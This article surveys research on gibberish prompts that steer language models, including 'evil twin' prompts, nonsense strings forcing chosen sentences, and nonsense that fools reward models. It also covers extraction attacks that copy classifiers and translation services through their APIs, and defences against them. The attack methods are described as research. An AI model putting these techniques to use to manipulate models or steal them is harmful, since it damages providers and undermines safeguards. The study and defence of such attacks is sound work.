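Suppose a model has only two possible responses, and the original prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A candidate prompt that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. A candidate that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.03, so it is the better match.

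A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each original prompt from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Because $\log P(d \mid p^*)$ is the same for every candidate prompt, the search only had to find the prompt that made those 100 responses most probable. The researchers call the result an evil twin, because it has the same effect as the original but looks like nonsense.

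They ran the search on 100 prompts, starting either from arbitrary tokens (a cold start) or from a guess by GPT-4 (a warm start). For the warm start, GPT-4 read the 100 responses and suggested a prompt that might have produced them. The table compares GPT-4's guesses with the twins the search produced from them.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of the guess | Divergence of the twin |
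|---|---|---|---|
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? | 14.0 | 4.3 |

If the logarithms are natural, a typical response to the original soil prompt is about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the prompt itself, and more than 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These ratios apply to whole responses, so the difference at each word is much smaller. Over all 100 prompts, the warm-start twin was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time. The cold-start twin, which was gibberish built from scratch, did about as well as GPT-4's fluent guess and was closer 54% of the time.

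GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it could read only the responses, while the search used Vicuna's own probabilities. GPT-4's question about soil also leaves out that the user wanted two ways. The search seems to have recovered this detail in the twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", since "két" is Hungarian for "two". Much of the readable wording in the warm-start twins probably comes from GPT-4. For example, in a prompt about associations with the word eternity, GPT-4 added quotation marks around the word, and the twin has them too.

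The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 warm-start twins to 14 models and asked GPT-4 to judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. On Vicuna-7B itself, 71 twins received the top mark, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. Meade and colleagues had found transfer much less reliable, but their strings had to overcome a model's safety training, and presumably few contained a readable version of the request.

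Melamed and colleagues ran two further tests of how the twins work. In the first test, they shuffled the tokens. In the Pythia family, this changed the responses to almost every original prompt more than the responses to its twin, but in a Mistral model the original was more sensitive in only 25% of pairs. In the second test, they replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a placeholder meaning "unknown". This generally changed the responses to the twins more than the responses to the originals, which suggests that a twin's effect does not come from just a few readable words. If it did, most of the replacements should have had little effect.

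The foreign fragments are apparently unnecessary, though. Melamed and colleagues repeated the search after removing about 15,000 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens, all of them absent from a collection of English text. The new twins matched the originals about as well as before. Penalising improbable wording made the twins more fluent but less accurate.

### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

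Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model write a chosen sentence word for word. Each search started from a row of exclamation marks, so the result could not contain remnants of a readable starting prompt. It ran for 1,000 rounds and succeeded if the model's most probable output contained the whole sentence. The table gives the success rates for 200 harmless sentences of each type.

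| Model | Openings of Wikipedia articles | News headlines | Openings of work emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

For all four models, the rate was even higher for a set of harmful sentences. With targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on the smaller Vicuna model and 71% on the smaller Llama model. With targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the smaller Llama model's rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

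The target also had to be something the model might plausibly write. Fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded when the target was random tokens, much as He and Glass had found with older chatbots. Cherepanova and Zou also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search made the ordinary model write 66% of 60 sentences about the books, and the retrained model 36%. Gibberish therefore seems to draw out text that the model was already fairly likely to produce, and to be much less able to make it produce unlikely text.

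Gibberish prompts sometimes made Llama 2 more likely to produce a target sentence than a plain English request did. In Cherepanova and Zou's comparison, the request asked the model to repeat the sentence and then gave the sentence itself. On Wikipedia targets, the smaller Llama model gave each token of the target a typical probability of about 0.55 after the gibberish and 0.15 after the request, possibly because chat models often begin with a polite introduction before repeating anything, which lowers the probability of starting with the target. For Vicuna, the plain request worked better.

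The gibberish prompts were fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Reordering at least four tokens broke over 95%. Deleting the punctuation from the Llama prompts broke 97%.

### An alien language or a few keywords?

These results have two possible explanations. The strings may work through features of text that are unfamiliar to people, so a comma or a fragment of code may carry meaning for a model. Alternatively, a few meaningful words may produce most of the effect, and the strange tokens around them may be mostly filler.

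The prompts' fragility favours the alien reading, since changes to filler shouldn't matter much. The low overlap between prompts and target sentences also favours it. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens appeared in the target, and that number had no significant link with success. But a word can be relevant without being in the target. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", though none of the targets did. One prompt for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis contained "wiki", "hen", "Road" and "Minnesota".

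Some of the failures also suggest that language models can make sense of unreadable prompts. One target was "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza". The prompt contained "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio", "finishing" and the German word for "second". The model wrote that Moskva was the second and final studio album by a different Russian band. The experiment counted this as a failure, although the prompt had conveyed nearly everything except the name and style of the band. Requiring an exact match makes any small edit look destructive, even if the new output is on the same subject.

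In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested the keyword interpretation directly. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, which simply continues text. They recorded how it continued passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208. One contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued it with "attack the body's own tissues."

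They first deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same, much as in input reduction. They could shorten 73.2% of the strings, and these lost an average of 2.6 tokens. About a fifth of all the tokens therefore had no effect on the continuation, probably because the search always fills ten places, even when fewer would do. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained.

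The last token could almost never be removed. It usually leads naturally into the continuation, as "they" leads into "attack". Most neighbouring tokens within the strings never occur side by side in Pythia's training data, but the last token of a string and the first token of its continuation occur together about as often as neighbouring tokens in normal text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common ones. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. Tokens with few such replacements tended to be keywords, and the replacements often had related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Tokens with hundreds were fillers. Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city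 in Canada".

"Filler" is a slightly misleading name, however. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer acceptable replacements out of 10,000, so nearly any random change would alter the output. Even true fillers could only be replaced, not removed, because the removable tokens had already been deleted. Shuffling the tokens also destroyed the continuation almost completely, even with the last token fixed, which Rakotonirina and colleagues had not expected. If the prompts were loose collections of keywords, shuffling should have had less effect.

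This partly explains the disagreement with the earlier replacement test. Melamed and colleagues tried only one replacement, the "unknown" placeholder, which is itself unusual in a prompt. They also measured any change in the probabilities of the responses, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether a short continuation stayed the same. A filler could easily affect the probabilities without changing the continuation.

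Ordinary text behaved in much the same way. When Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens from the original Wikipedia passages, they could remove 61% on average without changing the continuation. The last token was again by far the most important, and the shortened passages often looked like telegrams or lists of words. Shuffling these passages was as destructive as shuffling the gibberish. The model therefore doesn't seem to have separate ways of processing language and nonsense.

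Recognisable words and their associations seem to determine what the model writes about, and the last token determines how it begins. The odd tokens help determine the exact wording, which matters a great deal when the test requires an exact match. This conclusion rests mostly on models that only continue text. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in the study with instruction training, just 27% of the strings could lose a token, so they contained far fewer unnecessary tokens. The keyword explanation may also not cover every use of gibberish. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes nonsense that misleads reward models, which score other models' answers during training, and a high score has no subject for keywords to convey.

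### Can models answer questions from unnatural text?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can use the information in such text for a task other than the one the search optimized for. They shuffled the words of a normal sentence and inserted exclamation marks. A search then replaced tokens so that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could more easily translate the result back into the original. "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" became a jumble of code and German fragments that still contained "stock", "price", "last", "20%" and "GoldMine".

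They then asked questions about the text in plain English. One set of 100 texts described invented companies and people, so a model couldn't answer from memory. Another set contained 100 fairly easy school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models that were not used in the search.

| Model | Invented facts: original | Shuffled | Unnatural | Mathematics: original | Shuffled | Unnatural |
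|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of five models | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The shuffled column is the most informative comparison because that text contained all the original words, plus exclamation marks. The search made the text look worse to a person but made it much more useful to the models, so it must have added something. It may have added hints about which words belong together, since two models had to be able to reconstruct the sentence.

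The scores on invented facts somewhat overstate how well models understand the unnatural text, because the questions supply part of it. To answer "Which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative?", for example, a model only has to find something that looks like a company name. The mathematics problems are a better test because the model has to work out what each number refers to. On those problems, GPT-4o's number of correct answers fell by almost half when the text was unnatural.

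Duan and colleagues argue that models filter out the noise and then infer the meaning from the remaining words. To test the filtering, they removed each token in turn and measured the change in the model's final internal representation. Removing a token from the original sentence usually caused a larger change than removing an added one. To test the inference, they compared the model's internal representations of the unnatural and original texts as it read the question that followed. The representations became more similar, especially at the words relevant to the answer. But this might happen with any two texts followed by the same question, so the evidence would be stronger with an unrelated text as a control.

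Another comparison used versions of the original text that kept only its most influential tokens. With 70% of the tokens, Llama 3 70B solved 24% of the mathematics problems, compared with 75% for the unnatural text. This gap is only weak evidence that keywords are not enough, because the shortened problems had sometimes lost the facts needed to solve them. In the printed example, a starfish has 14 arms, and the number 14 is missing from all the shortened versions but present in the unnatural one.

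The most informative result, which Duan and colleagues mention as a limitation, is that the models did much worse when the search excluded the original words. The "unnatural language" is therefore largely the original sentence with its words rearranged and a lot of noise added, and there is little evidence that the noise could convey the meaning by itself.

### Can models learn from it?

Duan and colleagues also used unnatural text for training. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and converted them into unnatural text, leaving the answers in plain English. They then fine-tuned three base models on this set and on three others, in which the instructions were normal English, random tokens, or missing. The table gives average scores on MixEval, a collection of question-answering benchmarks.

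| Instructions in the training data | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unnatural text | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |

Models trained on unnatural instructions did almost as well as those trained on normal ones. When GPT-4o compared their answers to users' requests, the models trained on unnatural instructions won between 47% and 52% of the time.

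The row without instructions puts this in proportion. A model can learn a good deal about how to respond from the answers alone, so the two smaller models had only 2 to 4 points to gain from any instructions. Llama 3 70B had 13 points to gain, and the unnatural instructions supplied almost 12 of them. That is good evidence that it could connect the instructions with the answers. Random tokens were worse than nothing for all three models, perhaps because they teach a model that the instruction has no bearing on the answer. (Every answer here was a proper reply to the original instruction, unlike in model extraction with random words, where the training material is whatever the victim model replies.)

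Training on such text also made models better at reading it. Duan and colleagues converted 1,333 school mathematics problems into unnatural text for training and 654 for testing. After training on the unnatural problems, four models solved an average of 31.8% of the unnatural test problems. They averaged 20.6% after training on the same problems in normal English and 11.9% after training on random tokens.

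### Do irrelevant prompts improve benchmark scores?

So far the gibberish has taken the place of a meaningful text. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system prompt, the instruction a model receives before a user's question, can help when it is unrelated to the task. One of their prompts for graduate-level science questions casts the model as a sorter of coloured tiles. Only one tile fits the empty slot, and the model must be brief and end with that tile's letter.

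These prompts came from a search. A language model, told to avoid anything related to the task, wrote 24 candidates for each benchmark, and a filter rejected any with forbidden words. The search tested the candidates on training questions, kept the best five, and had the language model write 24 variations on them. It did this three times, then chose a winner on a separate set of questions. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, medicine and reasoning. The generic prompts are seven well-known ones, such as an instruction to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimises a relevant prompt for each benchmark.

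| Model | Best generic prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84 | 39.61 | 42.74 | 41.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.91 | 34.12 | 37.70 | 34.26 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.40 | 58.13 | 57.77 | 53.61 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.07 | 67.99 | 73.24 | 73.26 |

On the two smallest models, the irrelevant prompts scored slightly lower than the best generic prompt. On the largest model, they scored 13 points higher than the best generic prompt and 5 points higher than PromptWizard.

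Selection could explain much of this. The winning prompt is the best of up to 96 candidates, while nobody tuned the generic prompts to these models or benchmarks. The final scores come from questions that the search never used, so they are not the result of lucky guesses on the test, but selection can still matter. Suppose irrelevant prompts neither help nor harm on average, and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 96 would then typically be about 7 points above the average, even though irrelevance itself had no effect. Separating the effect of selection from that of irrelevance would require the candidates' average score before selection and the score with no system prompt, but the results table includes neither.

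PromptWizard is a fairer comparison because it also selects among prompts, and the irrelevant prompts beat it on three of the four models. However, the size of the gains on the largest model may be due to the length and format of its answers. With the generic prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved between 18% and 34% of the problems on MATH500, a set of competition problems, which is surprisingly low for a recent model of its size. With its irrelevant prompt, it solved 46%. Many of the generic prompts encourage long working, while the irrelevant ones tend to require a short reply with a fixed last line. If long answers ran out of space or ended in the wrong format, a prompt could raise the score without improving the reasoning.

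A transfer test also suggests that the format matters. Batorski and colleagues found irrelevant prompts for OLMo-3-7B that gave it 90% accuracy on school mathematics. Those they found for medical questions, which are multiple-choice, gave it 14% on the same mathematics problems, presumably because those prompts ask for the letter of an option. The format can't explain the whole effect, since on a benchmark of murder mysteries the smallest model scored near chance with a prompt that contained only the format rule.

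The prompts are also more relevant to their tasks than they look. A story in which exactly one tile fits a slot fairly describes a multiple-choice question. One of the prompts for the murder mysteries casts the model as a navigator and includes the instruction to "identify the correct vector". In another experiment, a prompt meant to make a model answer with prime numbers required a result that could not be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to the definition of a prime.

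To remove such hints, Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts made mostly of invented syllables, digits and symbols. They tested these prompts only on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Best generic prompt | Readable irrelevant prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.67 | 32.22 | 29.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.00 | 31.85 | 29.26 |
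| OLMo-3-7B | 34.44 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.11 | 54.44 | 55.19 |

The paper's comparison makes the gibberish look better on Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-3-7B because it uses a generic prompt that was not the best one for either model. Against the best generic prompt for each model, gibberish has a clear advantage only on Qwen3.5-27B. The scores move in steps of 1.11 points, which suggests a test of 90 questions. A score from so few questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

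Even these prompts contain some English. The example that Batorski and colleagues print for improving accuracy includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and a rule for the final line. Gibberish matched the readable stories on Qwen3.5-27B, so the stories probably added little there beyond these simple commands. Meaning did matter when the goal was to make the same model always choose option A. Readable prompts on the theme of coming first, such as one about a first breath, succeeded 99.73% of the time, compared with 56.67% for gibberish.

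Altering a prompt without a search to guide the changes usually makes a model perform worse. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to prompts lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 22.30% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, though the drop for the smallest model was not statistically significant.

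## How can random word sequences be used to copy a model?

Duan and colleagues trained on garbled instructions paired with carefully written answers. In model extraction, the answers come from the model that someone wants to copy, and the questions don't have to make sense. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned a sentiment classifier on random strings of words labelled by another classifier. The copy labelled 90.1% of real sentences from film reviews correctly, compared with 93.1% for the original.

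### Victim, queries and copy

Companies often sell access to a model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs without revealing the model's parameters. In an extraction attack, the model behind the interface is the victim. The attacker uses a query generator, a program that produces inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and records the victim's answer $g(x_i)$ to each. The attacker then trains a copy on the pairs

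$$\{(x_i,\; g(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{m}$$

as if the answers were labels from human annotators. This saves the cost of collecting real training data. It also gives the attacker white-box access to a model that resembles the victim, which makes it easier to search for inputs that fool the victim.

Krishna and colleagues built their own victims by fine-tuning BERT-large, the larger of two public versions of BERT, on one task at a time. The attacker started from the same public network but had none of the victim's training data. The researchers tested each copy on real examples and recorded its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, and its agreement, the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), among others, call agreement "fidelity" in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. A copy with high accuracy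 but low agreement would still be useful as a free classifier, but less useful for finding the victim's weaknesses.

### Writing the queries

The researchers compared two query generators, RANDOM and WIKI, both drawing on a large collection of Wikipedia articles. For sentiment, RANDOM builds a query as long as some sentence in the collection, choosing each word with equal probability from the 10,000 most common. WIKI takes a sentence from the collection and replaces only the rarer words, so much of it stays readable. The sentiment classifier labeled one WIKI query, "The hamlet was established in Light", positive with 99.99% probability.

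Tasks with two inputs needed extra rules because the right answer depends on how the inputs relate. The victim model almost always predicted "neutral" or "contradiction" when the premise and hypothesis were unrelated, and generally predicted "entailment" when the hypothesis was a shuffled copy of the premise. A copy can learn little from labels that hardly vary. If 99% of queries in a two-label task received the same label, the labels would have an entropy of 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

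Krishna and colleagues therefore made each hypothesis by taking the premise and replacing three words at random, which gave a better balance of labels. In a test with Wikipedia sentences as premises, the copy's accuracy was 52.0% when the hypothesis was an unrelated sentence, 56.1% when it was the shuffled premise, and 76.0% when it was the premise with three words replaced.

For SQuAD, RANDOM draws the words of the passage in proportion to how often they occur in the Wikipedia collection, so common words such as "the" appear about as often as in normal text. The question starts with a typical opening word such as "What", followed by 5 to 15 words from the passage and a question mark. Leaving out the opening word and question mark lowered the copy's score from 79.1 to 71.0 F1. Drawing the passage's words with equal probability lowered the score by about 8 points in a similar comparison. The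 attack therefore works much better when the random text reflects some knowledge of the task.

### How good were the copies?

In the main experiment, the attacker sent as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training set. BoolQ, the last task in the table, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | RANDOM copy | WIKI copy | Agreement, RANDOM | Agreement, WIKI |
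|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Failed | 66.8% | – | 72.5% |

The sentiment result is the easiest to explain. Pham and colleagues found that one word is often enough to label a review, so a copy that learned only about individual words could do well. If the queries averaged 20 words, each of the 10,000 words would appear about 135 times, each time in a string for which the victim gave a probability. That may be enough to estimate how far each word pushes the victim towards "positive" or "negative".

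The copy also repeats many of the victim's errors. The victim mislabels 6.9% of the sentences, the copy mislabels 9.9%, and the two disagree on 7.2%. Because there are only two labels, both must be wrong on 4.8% of the sentences, which is about 70% of the victim's mistakes. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because some sentences are hard for any classifier.

The copies resembled their victims much less on nonsense than on real questions. On new queries of the kind they had trained on, the SQuAD copies' agreement with the victim was only 50.5 F1 for RANDOM and 59.2 for WIKI. They apparently learned how the victim answers real questions better than how it answers gibberish, even though the RANDOM copies had trained only on gibberish.

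On BoolQ, training on RANDOM queries did not converge. Krishna and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers contain too little information about such a complex task, or that the victim model was too inaccurate to learn from. A model that always gave the more common answer would score 62.1%, so even the WIKI copy had learned little. With 50 times as many queries, at a cost of about $516, the WIKI copy reached 72.7%.

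Each sentiment query cost less than a tenth of a cent, as estimated from Google's prices for comparable services at the time. This excludes the cost of training the copy. An attacker might pay even less, since some providers offer free queries and many models can be queried through public web pages.

The next table shows how the number of queries affected the RANDOM copies. The last row shows what BERT-large achieved with real SQuAD questions and answers.

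| Training examples, as a multiple of the victim's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, RANDOM | 75.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| Inference, RANDOM | 59.1% | 70.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| SQuAD, RANDOM (F1) | 60.6 | 68.5 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD, real data (F1) | 84.1 | 86.6 | 90.6 | – | – |

For sentiment, about 13,500 queries costing $12 gave most of the achievable performance, while SQuAD scores kept rising with more queries. A copy made with about 876,000 random queries scored between BERT-large copies made with 8,760 and 17,520 real questions, so a real question was worth roughly 50 to 100 random ones. Random queries can still be cheaper, because people have to write and answer the real ones.

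### What does pre-training contribute?

Random words can't teach a network what English sentences are like. BERT had learned much of that from ordinary text before the attack, so the queries only had to teach it the task. To see how much this mattered, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a question-answering network whose 1.3 million parameters start at random values. They trained it with and without GloVe, a ready-made table of word embeddings learned from a large body of text. The version with GloVe started with some knowledge of words, but neither version started with knowledge of how words combine in sentences.

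| Network trained as the copy | Real questions, victim's answers | WIKI queries | RANDOM queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 90.6* | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| QANet with GloVe | 79.5 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| QANet without GloVe | 70.3 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

The starred figure is for the dataset's own answers. All the figures are F1 scores.

With GloVe, QANet scored 79.5 when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions, so it could learn the task. On random queries it scored 23.6 points lower, while BERT-large lost 11.5. The gap was wider on WIKI queries, where QANet lost 20.6 points and BERT-large lost 4.5. This is good evidence that pre-training matters, although QANet also differs from BERT in size and design. Training BERT-large from random starting values would have better isolated the effect of pre-training.

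The attacker doesn't need to use the same network as the victim. XLNet-large, a stronger pre-trained model, made better copies of the BERT-large victim than BERT-large did. The XLNet-large copies scored 80.9 with RANDOM queries and 89.2 with WIKI queries. BERT-large also copied a smaller BERT victim better than the smaller BERT did. If this pattern holds generally, extraction gets easier as freely available pre-trained models improve.

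### Why noise had failed on deeper networks

Researchers had copied very simple models with random inputs before. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a 2016 paper, describes an attack that works by solving equations. In logistic regression, the model computes the probability *p* of one class from a list of *d* input numbers *x*, and

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w^{\mathsf{T}}x + b$$

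where *w* is a list of *d* weights and *b* is a constant. An attacker who knows *x* and *p* has one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to recover the whole model. The inputs can be meaningless, as long as they don't repeat the same information.

Deep networks don't allow this shortcut, and several attempts to copy them with noise failed. Krishna and colleagues report that victim models tended to assign most noise inputs to one class, the same problem that unrelated premises and hypotheses caused. Real inputs worked better in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where copies of text classifiers agreed with their victims 2.11 times as often, on average, when the queries were selected step by step from public data as when they were uniform noise. For image classifiers the factor was 4.70.

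In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) copied a small image network using only random black and white pixels. The copy recognized handwritten digits with 96% accuracy and Japanese characters from the KMNIST dataset with 82%. But the attacker knew the network's architecture and received all of its output probabilities.

Those probabilities can be informative even when the same class always gets the highest one. If the victim labels every noise image "8", the labels are useless, but a probability for "3" that rises from 0.01 to 0.04 still indicates which pixels make an image more like a 3. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) explains in a similar way why its copy of a clothing classifier could recognise types of clothing that were missing from the queries, even when the victim had given those types low probabilities on every image.

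The successful copies of BERT therefore seem to differ from the earlier failures in that they were pre-trained and their queries followed rules that kept the labels varied. Later attacks on image classifiers vary the queries automatically. *Marich* (2023) describes these attacks as starting with noise and using the victim's responses to train a second network, which generates more informative queries.

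### Can a provider prevent copying?

A provider could return only the chosen label and keep the probabilities secret, but this hardly affected the WIKI copies. Their accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on sentiment and from 77.8% to 77.1% on inference. The probabilities evidently added little when the labels were varied.

Since the queries are nonsense, the provider could also try to detect them. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real inputs from WIKI queries, using the victim model's scores and its last-layer representation of the text. When the classifier detects a fake, the API returns a random answer. The classifier's accuracy was about 99% or higher on WIKI and RANDOM queries, for inference and SQuAD. Its accuracy was 87.4% on real inference examples with shuffled words.

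These tests used equal numbers of real and fake queries, but a real service would receive mostly real ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine queries, and one query in 1,000 came from an attacker, about ten genuine queries would get a random answer for every fake one caught. The researchers point out that some legitimate queries are unusual, and that an attacker could search for nonsense that gets past the detector. Detecting nonsense does nothing against someone who can easily collect real inputs, so it is most useful for tasks where such inputs are hard to find.

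A "no answer" option lets the victim model reject nonsense queries. The SQuAD victim marked 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries as unanswerable. On real answerable questions, the victim scored 82.1 F1, the WIKI copy 67.6 and the RANDOM copy 26.6. The attack is still possible if the attacker discards the queries marked unanswerable, but it becomes more expensive. At the estimated SQuAD rates, collecting 87,599 answered queries would cost roughly $4,100 with RANDOM and $540 with WIKI.

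Watermarking is meant to prove the theft afterwards. For a random 0.1% of queries, the API gives a deliberately wrong answer and stores it. If a suspected copy later gives the same wrong answers to the same queries, it probably learned them from the victim model. On the inference task, a copy trained for three passes through the data repeated 52.8% of the planted answers, and one trained for ten passes repeated 87.2%. A copy made without watermarks gave those answers only 2.8% of the time. The watermarks lowered the copies' accuracy on normal examples by at most one percentage point.

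Watermarking can't stop anyone from making a copy, and the provider can test only models it can query. An attacker who expects watermarks can also use new queries to train a second copy from the first, or return random answers to any query that matches one used in the attack. Watermarking also gives a wrong answer to one in every thousand honest queries.

### Copying translation systems with ordinary sentences

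Source text for translation is easy to collect, so there is little reason to use random words to copy a translation model. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent normal sentences to translation services and trained copies on the translations.

They first practised on their own German-to-English systems. The victim scored 34.6 BLEU on TED talks. A copy with the same architecture and source sentences scored 34.4, and one with a different architecture, trained on three times as many sentences from European Parliament debates, scored 33.8. BLEU scores between the copies' outputs and their victims' ranged from 63.2 to 69.7. Two systems trained separately on the same data scored 62.1 against each other, so the copies resembled their victims more than a second system trained on the victims' own data would.

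The researchers then copied three commercial services for English to German, using about 4.5 million sentences.

| Service | Official system, news | Copy, news | Official system, TED talks | Copy, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

For Nepali to English, the copy of Google's system scored 22.0 and the original 22.1, while the best public system had scored 15.1. Translating all the English sentences through the official APIs would have cost $12,803 at Google and $6,000 at Bing. The researchers estimate that an attacker could get the translations for about $10 by automating a service's free web page, if nothing limits the number of requests.

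The copies also made it easier to attack the originals. Wallace and colleagues used a copy's gradients to find small changes to the input that reverse the meaning of a word in the translation. Between 12% and 23% of the changes that worked on the copies also worked on the commercial services. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C. Attacks built on an ordinary translation model, trained on public data, worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those built on the copy. These results date from April 2020.

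To defend against copying, they proposed returning a slightly different translation that misleads the copy during training. If *g* is the gradient that the normal translation would produce in the copy and $\tilde{g}$ is the gradient from an alternative, the defence looks for the alternative with the lowest value of

$$\cos(g, \tilde{g}) = \frac{g^{\mathsf{T}}\tilde{g}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{g}\rVert}$$

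A value of 1 means both translations would change the copy's parameters in the same direction, and a negative value means the changes would be in partly opposite directions. The provider doesn't know the copy's parameters, so it calculates the gradients on ten stand-in models. For each sentence, it generates 100 alternative translations and rejects those that differ too much from the normal one.

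In one setting, this lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the victim's own score from 34.6 to 33.8. The provider loses 0.8 points of quality and uses a lot of extra computation to lower the copy's score by 1.8 points, which is a poor tradeoff for a service with far more honest users than attackers.

### Extraction from large language models

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that extraction now includes recovering a model's training data and stealing the hidden prompts that companies write to control it, as well as copying what the model does. To copy a language model's abilities, attackers still send it queries and train a smaller model on the answers.

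Nonsense queries no longer seem to play much part in model extraction. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extraction methods, compared six attacks, none of which uses random words. Four take prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of which is messages real users sent to chatbots. With so many genuine prompts freely available, an attacker has little need to invent text. A chat model's reply to random words would probably also be less useful than a classifier's, because a classifier has to choose one of the task's labels, while a chat model can ask what the user meant. Random words might still be useful against specialised classifiers whose real inputs are hard to obtain.

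The benchmark also shows how hard it is to measure what an attacker gains. In the main comparison, the victim was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, and the copy started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions. The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains the copy directly on the victim's answers to prompts from the pool. The copy's average accuracy on six tests was 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. The results don't include the small model's accuracy before the attack, but so little change suggests that it learned few new abilities from the victim. More queries had clearly helped the copies of BERT, which started with no training on the task.

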